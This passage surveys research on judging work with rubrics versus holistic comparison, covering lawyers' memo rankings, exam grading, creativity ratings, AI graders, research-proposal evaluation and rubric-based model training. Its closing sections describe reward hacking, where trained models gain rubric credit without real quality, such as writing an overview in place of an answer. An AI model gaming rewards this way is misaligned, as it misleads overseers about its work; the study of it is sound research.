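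Random guessing would be right 50% of the time and have an average rank correlation of 0, so an accuracy of 54.2% and a correlation of 0.150 both mean that the rubrics did little better than chance. The correlation is also coarse because there are only three levels to rank, and swapping two neighboring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

A company that ranks AI models can pool hundreds of choices, so the correlation is more relevant to it than the 66.9%. The 66.9% matters more to a partner choosing once between two memos, who would have about a one-in-three chance of disagreeing with the intended order.

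Adding more lawyers would not necessarily make rubric scores more accurate, because averaging can't remove an error that comes from the criteria themselves. Comparisons can have the same problem, since a large panel shows what lawyers prefer on average, which may not be good legal work.

### Did the lawyers just prefer longer work?

The version meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a judge who always picked the longer version would have scored almost perfectly. The excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one. The lawyers chose the longer version only about two thirds of the time, so they clearly weren't judging by length alone, but it could still have influenced them.

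Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite weaker versions until they were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewriting.

The researchers split the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

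This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over a coin toss (0.133 out of 0.203). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining share. It also assumes that being longer helped the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter hurt it, and that nothing else changed. But the 66% is not simply a measure of bias, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting could therefore have made the weaker versions better.

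The lawyers didn't score the reversed versions with the rubrics, so it isn't clear how much of the comparisons' lead would remain. If length influenced the comparisons more than it influenced the rubric scores, the lead would shrink.

### Were the rubrics aimed at the right qualities?

Rubrics can't recover differences in qualities they don't cover. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 items from five of the rubrics, and the researchers used these explanations to match 67 of the items (80%) to the six qualities they had varied, mostly to completeness. So most of the items were relevant to those qualities, but the rubrics may have covered depth, judgment and nuance only thinly.

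About three quarters of the time, two versions at different levels got the same score on a criterion. Excellent versions scored higher than intermediate ones on 14.1% of the criterion comparisons and lower on 10.5%. This might be because many items checked whether something was present. If all three versions of a memo name the termination clause, a yes-or-no item about the clause can't show which version analyzes it best. The rubrics' total scores varied widely, so the problem wasn't that everything got nearly full marks. Removing the penalties for errors made little difference.

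The study is therefore strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank work that differs mainly in depth and polish, but weaker evidence against rubrics in general, because a rubric that described several levels of analytical quality might have done better.

The most experienced lawyers gained least from comparison. They should have gained most if comparison lets experts use knowledge they can't put into words, as its supporters often say.

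| Years of experience | Comparisons in the intended order | Rubric scores in the intended order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Some of these groups are very small, with only three lawyers in the first row. The veterans may have cared less about length, or had a different idea of excellence from the one in the model's instructions. If so, their lower figures wouldn't mean they were worse judges. Another possible explanation for the overall result is that choosing between two memos is easier than scoring one, which would help beginners as well.

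### Grading law exams

Law schools have another reason to keep criteria, because students can challenge their grades. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade written legal answers, begins with how much human graders disagree. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same set of essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96, as the formula for averaging independent raters predicts. A large panel can make up for the lack of a rubric, but law schools don't have enough professors to assign 17 to every exam.

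In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 answers using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale that goes up to 18. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a points scheme and 2.94 among those with one.

Writing such a scheme is hard because a legal question can have more than one defensible answer. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl gives an example in which question A is worth four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who argues well that the answer is no never reaches B. If the total stays at ten, the student gets at most four points for a good answer. If the examiner rescales the total to four, the student can get full marks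 for much less work. The rubric needs a separate path for students who answer no, and the examiner has to decide how much work on that path would be comparable to answering both questions.

A points scheme can also give a high score to an answer with an error serious enough to fail it. In a Polish study, an AI grader with the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written court judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores from 8 to 37. Requiring answers to avoid certain errors might have prevented this, but nobody tested such a requirement.

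Nagl accepts that comparison did better in the lawyers' study but doubts that the result applies to exams. Real exam answers often differ in which legal issues they discuss, which a rubric can easily record. A student also can't learn from a ranking why an answer failed, whereas German examiners must give candidates the essential reasons for a grade. And a student's place in a ranking can change just because stronger classmates took the same exam. These are good reasons to prefer rubrics where people need to check and contest a grade, but most of them don't show that rubrics make grades more accurate.

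A judge can also compare two answers using a rubric. The review describes a study of 205 student answers from four US law-school finals. GPT-5 tracked the professor's grades closely when it had the professor's rubric, and comparing answers in pairs with the same rubric did about as well as grading them one at a time. This suggests that both methods can use a good rubric where one exists, and that the contrast in the lawyers' study may not be between comparing and scoring as such.

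### Judging creativity without defining it

Creative work is even harder to judge by criteria, since part of its value can be that nobody expected it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile avoided the problem with the consensual assessment technique, which she described in 1982. People who know the field rate a set of collages, poems or stories for creativity. They work independently, judge the works against one another, and get no definition of creativity or list of criteria. If they agree well enough, the researcher averages their ratings.

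The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, by contrast, score people's ideas by explicit criteria. In a typical exercise, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object. Scorers have counted the ideas and the different kinds of idea, and assessed how rare and how detailed the ideas are. Trained scorers can apply these criteria quite consistently, but someone can do well by listing many dull ideas. Torrance's tests are meant to show how creative a person could be, while Amabile's technique rates something a person has already made, so a low correlation between them wouldn't show which is better.

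The results of Amabile's method depend heavily on who the judges are. James Kaufman and colleagues (2008) had 10 experts and 106 students rate the same 205 short poems, and the two groups' ratings correlated at only about 0.2. Experts may also agree with each other because they share a fashion in taste. This is hard to correct under Amabile's definition, by which work is creative to the extent that suitable judges agree it is.

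Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) that researchers shouldn't always want creative judges to agree. They had 28 professionals judge advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps made by AI models. The professionals first chose between two outputs at a time, then rated each output from 1 to 5 on how faithfully it followed the instructions, how usable it was and how good it looked.

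Reviewers agreed more about whether an output followed the instructions than about how it looked. One reviewer compared an image to luxury fashion photography, and another thought the same image looked cheap. Agreement also changed with the stage of the work. The table shows Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| | First ideas | Mockup | Final refinement |
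|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Web pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

For the advertising images, the reviewers' comments focused more on easily checked features as the work progressed. Only 3% mentioned typography at the first stage, compared with about 34% at the last. For web pages, the reviewers clearly preferred one model's first ideas, but by the end all four models produced acceptable pages and the reviewers chose more by taste. Criteria therefore seem to be most useful while some of the work still has obvious faults, which is not always in the later stages.

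The reviewers' comments also suggest that they tended to rule out unusable work first, then prefer work that followed the instructions, and use appearance to decide close cases. An ordinary weighted sum wouldn't reproduce this order of priorities.

Hopkins and colleagues treat much of the disagreement as legitimate differences in taste, but some of it could also come from carelessness or different ways of using the scale. Asking the same people to rate the same work again would help separate these explanations, since taste should be fairly stable. Each kind of work also had only five reviewers.

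If reviewers can legitimately disagree about how an image looks, an average score for appearance can be misleading. An image that half the reviewers love and half dislike may get the same 3 out of 5 as one that bores everybody. A client looking for something distinctive would want to know which of the two it is.

### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Criteria can also change what people think of the work. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that Consumer Reports experts had ranked from 1st to 44th out of 45. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who only rated the jams.

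Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their ratings to match, even if lumpiness had little to do with how much they enjoyed the jam. In a second experiment, students chose psychology courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others rated every piece of information about every course, which is closer to using a rubric. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Rating all the details seemed to make the courses look more alike, as averaging over many attributes may have done with jobs in Cho's experiment.

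The jam results are evidence against criteria that inexperienced judges invent, but weaker evidence against a list written by someone who knows the subject. The magazine's experts had themselves rated each jam on 16 characteristics, including sweetness and aroma. Their training had taught them what to look for, whereas the students had to make up their reasons on the spot.

John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) repeated the test with two other kinds of question. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. Hammond had found a similar pattern among highway engineers, who judged a road's attractiveness best by intuition and its traffic capacity best by analysis.

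## AI judges with and without rubrics

Language models now do a lot of grading, and the effect of a rubric is easier to test on them than on people. A developer can give the same model the same memo twice, once with the rubric and once without, and no memory of one attempt carries over to the other. This is harder with human markers because they can't forget a rubric they have read.

### What each judge sees

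The memo about a change of control earned 3 points out of 6 because it found both clauses but left out the deadline and cited a provision that doesn't exist. A developer could have an AI judge grade it in three ways, each time giving the judge the contract and the memo. The judge's answers here are invented.

| Set-up | What else the judge gets | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | A request to rate the memo from 0 to 6 | 5 |
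| Whole rubric in one prompt | The same request, with all four criteria and their points | 4 |
| One request per criterion | "Does the memo name the termination clause?", then each other criterion in a fresh request | Yes, yes, no, yes |

In the last row a program does the arithmetic: 3 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 3.

Without a rubric, the judge may reward the clear prose and never look up the invented provision. With the whole rubric, it has a list of what to check, but it still combines the results itself. It might give 4 instead of 3 because the invented provision hardly affects the advice. That could be a mistake, or a sensible allowance for something the rubric's author didn't foresee. If each criterion is sent in a separate request, the judge can't make such an allowance.

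Developers can also ask for a separate answer on every criterion in a single request. This is cheaper because the model processes the contract only once, but each answer can influence the next.

### One prompt or many

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods, using five language models as judges and four benchmarks of open-ended tasks that experts had graded. One method put the whole rubric in a single prompt, and another graded each criterion separately. The others were a list-of-items method, metaprompting, in which a model helps write the grading prompt, and DSPy, software that searches for a better prompt automatically.

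The single prompt did best, reducing the average error against the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it was at least as accurate as human graders without expert knowledge, and it took less than a thousandth as much time and money. Splitting by criterion consistently did worse than the simpler methods. The list of items had no general advantage, though it may help with small models or tasks that have many itemized criteria.

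This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that errors on separate criteria average out, because that argument assumes the errors are independent, and here the same model reads the same text every time. Scoring each criterion in a fresh request keeps one score from influencing the next, but each request still includes the whole memo, so its attractive prose can affect every score. Also, if the experts weighed the criteria in their heads, a model making an overall judgment could match their scores better than a fixed sum would, even if the experts weighed the criteria badly.

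*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of asking for a judgment. One test used 250 responses to written instructions. Three human experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction. Two models from 2024 then did the same.

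The table shows Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges order pairs of items. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| What the AI judge gave | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, three graded examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no answers, one request each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
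| Yes-or-no answers, all in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The clearest result is the difference between the last two rows. When the models answered all the questions in one request, they leaned heavily toward "yes". Such leniency raises scores and also narrows the gaps between them. Suppose a judge wrongly ticks a fifth of the criteria that a response fails. A response that meets nine criteria out of ten gets 9.2 on average, and one that meets four gets 5.2. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4, so other errors are more likely to reverse their order.

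Huynh and colleagues also conclude that the models did worse on the separate questions than on the overall score. That comparison is weaker, because each row measures agreement with a different set of human answers. The overall scores have five levels, while a yes-or-no answer has only two, and this limits how high tau can go. The judges' answers were probabilities of "yes", so they rarely tied. If the humans said "yes" 80% of the time, a judge that gave every "yes" a higher probability than every "no" would still only reach

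√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.57

Against that ceiling, 0.464 looks rather good. The figures are better evidence for asking the questions separately than for not asking them at all.

### Scoring student essays

The same researchers tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on student essays that people had graded both as a whole and on four or five separate criteria. This table shows only the GPT-4o results, and the ranges cover the separate criteria.

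| Essay task | Overall score | One request per criterion | The same, with examples and more context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.472–0.554 |
| Essay about a source text | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.639–0.698 |
| Essay about another source text | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.546–0.676 |

For the persuasive essay, GPT-4o agreed with people more on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that scoring the criteria separately helped there because the overall rubric was unusually complicated. However, with the same rubric, Llama agreed with people more on the overall score (0.576) than on any separate criterion.

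Part of the difference between the first two columns may come from examples rather than from splitting the score into criteria. The prompt for the overall score included 10 to 18 graded essays, while the original prompts for the separate criteria had none. Adding three examples and some context to each of those prompts improved GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion. Llama gained much less from these additions and often did slightly worse on the persuasive essay.

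Each model's overall and separate scores also agreed more closely (tau of 0.67 to 0.88) than the human ones did (0.59 to 0.68). Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a consistent idea of essay quality. But a halo effect would produce much the same result, and the human scores came from different people, who had more room to disagree.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) varied how much of the rubric the judge saw. One version of the prompt gave only the scale and the names of any separate traits, such as "grammar" or "organization". The other also described what an essay at each level looks like. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

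| What the judge scored | Llama 3.1 70B, short prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, full rubric | Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | Llama 3.1 405B, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.533 | 0.601 | 0.496 | 0.592 |
| Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.201 | 0.214 |

The full rubric helped all five models in the study give an overall score, but it lowered agreement in seven of the ten comparisons when they scored separate traits. The prompt listed all the traits together, so six sets of detailed descriptions may have been too much to apply at once. The rows can't show whether overall scoring is easier in general, because each comes from different essays by different students.

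The gain on the overall score probably came partly from correcting how harsh the judge was. For a judge J and human scores H, this kappa can be written as

2 r s_J s_H / (s_J² + s_H² + d²)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, s_J and s_H are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. If both standard deviations are 1 point and r is 0.6, kappa is 0.6 for a judge with the right average and 0.4 for one that marks a point too low, even though both put the essays in the same order.

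The 70B model marked 0.39 points too low on average without the rubric and 0.05 points too low with it. If the standard deviations were about 1 point, this change alone would raise kappa from 0.533 to about 0.57, more than halfway to 0.601. So the rubric may have helped mainly by showing the model what a 3 or a 4 should look like.

Developers can correct constant harshness more easily. They can have people grade a small sample, measure how far the judge's scores fall below theirs, and add the difference to the judge's scores. Kucia and colleagues found that very small samples were often enough to detect harshness on traits like grammar, but detecting it on traits like content usually took much larger ones.

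### Checklists only for the doubtful cases

An AI judge may not need a checklist if it gives the same verdict every time. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* by running each judge ten times without one. If the judge always preferred the same response, they kept the verdict. If it was split, say seven to three, they could have it judge again with a checklist. They tried several thresholds for how divided the votes had to be before using a checklist, eight models as judges, and six ways of having GPT-4o write the checklists.

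Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when the judges chose between two responses, but no significant difference when they scored each response from 1 to 5. Six of the eight judges did worst at choosing between responses when they had no checklist, though in scoring, a poor checklist could be worse than none.

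The two tests differed in how much the humans agreed with each other, as well as in the form of the verdict. The human judges had agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, so most pairs had a clear right answer that a checklist could help find. The human experts' scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones. Even a much better judge would have had trouble showing an improvement against such noisy scores.

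The method also can't correct a bias that the judge applies every time. If a judge always prefers the longer response, all ten of its votes will agree, so the method never gives it the checklist.

### When one criterion is easier to judge

"Does the response state that Mount Everest is 8,849 meters high?" is an easy question because it contains the answer, so the judge only has to compare two numbers. One of Furuhashi and colleagues' methods for writing checklists included likely answers in this way, and it worked best for GPT-4o both in choosing between responses and in scoring them. By contrast, a typical checklist item for a task about working from home was whether the suggestions were "actionable and clear". The judge still has to decide what counts as clear, much as it would when judging the whole response.

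HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses narrow criteria to judge AI replies about health, a subject where general impressions can be dangerous. Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care, for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides separately whether a reply meets each one, and a formula adds up the points.

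OpenAI checked these decisions against doctors' own, using a set of criteria that apply to many conversations. It averaged two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". An F1 score combines how many cases the grader finds with how often it is right. GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.71, where 1 is perfect and tossing a coin gives at most about 0.5. It scored higher than the average doctor in five of the seven themes. Even when a criterion is written down, doctors evidently disagree quite often about whether it is met.

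A narrow criterion doesn't seem to be enough to make models agree with people. Grammar is narrower than overall essay quality, yet the essay models graded grammar and conventions especially harshly. In Huynh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o also agreed with people less about language than about content. A model can notice every misplaced comma, but the human raters may have had a different idea of how many a good essay can contain, and the word "grammar" doesn't specify a number.

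Splitting a judgment into parts can also help when no formula combines them. In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-4 label how relevant web pages were to searches. Its labels agreed better with people's when it first scored how well a page matched the searcher's likely intent and how trustworthy the page was, then gave an overall score in the same answer. Similarly, in Kahneman's army interviews, the closing impression was useful after the interviewers had scored each trait. The finding also fits the RAND result, since the model had all the information together and did the weighing itself.

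### Criteria written by people and by models

Doctors' time is expensive, so many developers have a language model write the criteria. Furuhashi and colleagues compared 158 checklist items from GPT-4o with 116 that people had written for the same instructions. More than half of the items appeared in both sets. For example, both had an item on whether a letter of recommendation was about 250 words long. The items that only people had written tended to be about the output's format, while those that only the model had written often covered points that the instruction didn't mention but that seemed important for a good response.

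The researchers then removed checklist items one at a time and measured how each removal changed one small model's agreement with human scores. In checklists that had made agreement worse overall, about 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that agreement improved without them, though usually only a little. But when the researchers read a sample of the harmful items, they thought more than 85% were reasonable, and about three quarters of those matched something on the human lists.

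Furuhashi and colleagues think this reflects inconsistency in the human scores, and the experts' low agreement supports this view. A reasonable item can also do harm if the judge answers it wrongly or gives it too much weight. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, so a developer who deleted every "harmful" item could end up with a checklist that is worse for the task, even though it fits the raters' habits better.

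The overlap is encouraging for tasks whose instructions specify what the response should contain, but it is weaker evidence about expert work. A model that misses the consent clause in a contract won't write a criterion about it, and if the same model is the judge, it will probably miss the clause again. FrontierCode relied on maintainers for this kind of expert knowledge.

### Choosing between research proposals

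Research proposals are even harder to judge, because nobody knows yet whether the research will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The study began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. After filtering, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question.

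Their rubric had scales from 1 to 5 for the research direction, the approach and the proposal overall. On the overall scale, 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 an idea from someone in a research training program, and 5 an idea from an experienced full-time researcher. The suggested overall score was a weighted average of the other two, with more weight on whichever mattered more in that area of research. This made the rubric closer to a holistic one than to a list of points.

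Working alone, the researchers first scored the proposals and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
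| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experts using the same rubric agreed barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. The last row shows that discussion alone did not produce this increase. Two people who talk may reach a shared view without coming any closer to what another pair decides. Even among the confident judgments, agreement rose only from 59% to 68%, and with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, chance could produce a difference of that size.

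The recorded discussions show why the experts had disagreed. A language model helped sort the reasons.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
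| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A more detailed rubric could fix the weights, and a conversation can clear up a misreading, but neither can show whether a technique will work, which the research is supposed to find out.

To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least 2 points apart. Four proposals would have dominated the result, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. In 74 of them, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. They therefore estimated human accuracy by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference they were checking.

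The estimate was 77%. It may be slightly low, because a proposal can lose just because its scorer was harsher. Where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. Both figures apply to cases where one expert already saw a clear difference, so they don't show how well researchers can rank proposals in general. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences.

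### How the models did, and what the rubric changed

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched them 41% of the time. With 92 pairs to judge, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so nearly all the models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing.

Even the 60% is less impressive than it looks, because it is the best of many attempts. A guesser has about a 4% chance of getting 55 or more of the 92 pairs right. Among 19 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does so is

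1 − 0.96¹⁹ = 0.54

But there is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. With more reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each one alone and the researchers compared the scores. Unlike the lawyers, it did hardly any better comparing proposals than scoring them.

The 60% result came from prompts that included the researchers' rubric. Without it, Fable 5 scored 46%.

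| Model | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% |

Of the 19 models, 15 did better with the rubric and 4 did worse, and the average rose from about 47% to 52%. The rubric generally seems to have helped, but mostly by moving the models from slightly below chance to slightly above it, since a description of a good proposal doesn't much help a judge that can't recognize one.

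The models also failed to follow the rubric's instruction to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, since all of them answered it well enough. When both proposals answered the same question, the models still relied on this in 42% of their explanations, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. It averaged 60% overall, so it must have been right about only four or so of the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

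Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments gave mixed results. With examples and the rubric, Kimi K3 rose to 66%, but Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers had every model judge both orders and averaged the results.

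Newer models weren't clearly better than older ones in the tests by Baig and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the 19 models, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, the newest, released nine months later, scored 51%.

### Leaving the verdict to experts or to experiments

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and slide presentations. Experienced professionals supplied the tasks, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. A client may care about layout and tone as well as correctness, and an expert who compares two finished products can weigh all three without listing them as criteria.

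This takes a lot of expert time, so OpenAI also built an automated grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. That gap is much smaller than in TASTE, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because GDPval's graders could call two pieces of work equally good, while TASTE kept only pairs with a clear difference. A finished presentation also gives a judge more evidence than a plan for research that nobody has done.

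Running the research would avoid the need for anyone's opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had AI models and human experts design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent carried out the models' experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison between models. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing for its experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

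This is consistent with TASTE. The models in TasteVal had a fixed problem and could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas the judges in TASTE had to say in advance which problem and plan were better. Part of the gap between models and people in TASTE may also reflect differences of opinion rather than poor judgment, and only the results of the proposed research could show how much. For many safety proposals, those results would depend on how future AI systems behave.

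## When criteria become the target

Most of the studies so far tested criteria on work that already existed, but a good criterion can stop working once people gain something by meeting it. Suppose a law firm notices that its best memos nearly always state the notice deadline. Stating the deadline is a useful criterion, because lawyers who do it tend to be careful about everything else too. If the firm pays a bonus for each memo that states the deadline, all its lawyers will include it, and it will no longer show who was careful. The formulas that beat experts at predicting students' grades had less of this problem, because the students weren't trying to score well on them.

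### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought a fixed salary would be better, because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

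The two economists showed that the opponents could be right, using the case of a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can tell whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure how careful the work is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builder will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The value of the job is the hours of careful work multiplied by the hours spent on keeping to the schedule. The homeowner can ask for four hours of each, and the value is 4 × 4 = 16. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, every hour of careful work costs the builder money. The builder may now work ten hours a day, but spends all of them on speed, and the value is 0 × 10 = 0.

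The best contract in this case has no bonus at all, because the builder can move hours freely and takes no pride in careful work. A bonus does less harm if one task makes the other easier, for instance if drilling grammar helps a teacher teach writing. When the tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another worker without strong incentives.

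They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test. Once students had the answers, the test no longer measured even the basic skills it was meant to cover. Developers run into both problems when they train language models on rubric scores.

### How the training works

Developers who train a model this way usually repeat four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
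2. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion in the question's rubric.
3. A program turns the verdicts into a single number, the reward.
4. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. It then adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more likely and answers like the worse ones less likely.

The reward is usually the same weighted sum that graders use, divided by the total weight. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The adjustment makes everything in the last answer more likely, including any useless paragraph and anything the judge credited by mistake. Over hundreds of rounds, small advantages like these can add up to **reward hacking**, in which the score rises without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

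### What training on rubrics has achieved

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, a larger model wrote a rubric based on a reference answer. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. An answer earns 5 points for applying the standard formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and 5 for recommending only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

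The table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The untrained model scored 0.08. The ranges cover rubrics written by two different models.

| How the judge set the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 0.249 |
| Overall score, reference answer in view | 0.316 |
| A few general criteria, summed | 0.247 |
| Criteria for each question, summed | 0.256–0.298 |
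| Overall score, criteria for each question in view | 0.311–0.319 |

The best result with a rubric was 28% higher than the result without one. (These figures come from the paper's first version. A later version reports gains of up to 31% in medicine and 7% on difficult science questions.)

General criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness, were no better than no rubric. The reference answer alone did nearly as well as the best rubric, so much of the gain may have come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. In a separate comparison, models trained with rubrics written without reference answers did worse (32.4% compared with 35.9%).

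Training a model on one overall score, given by a judge with the criteria in view, worked better than training it on a sum of separate verdicts. This is surprising because HealthBench also scores answers by summing separate verdicts, which should have favored the model trained that way. Gunjal and colleagues think the judge balanced the criteria for each question better than their fixed weights did.

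In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared training on checklists with the more usual method, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences to give each answer a single score. They found that checklists worked better. They wanted each item to cover only one aspect of quality and to be easy to verify, because wrongly giving credit tends to harm training more than wrongly withholding it. A model that gets credit for a trick will repeat it. In early runs, their models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied the checklist.

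### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

HealthBench scores can't show whether a model has improved in ways that the criteria miss, or even whether it meets the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested these two questions separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts.

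Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which an answer had newly gained credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three checking models rejected it. With the weak judge, the reward kept climbing during training, but the share of new credit that was wrong also rose, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

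The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of error in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied points as stated, or gave credit for related points.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of the last kind. A patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

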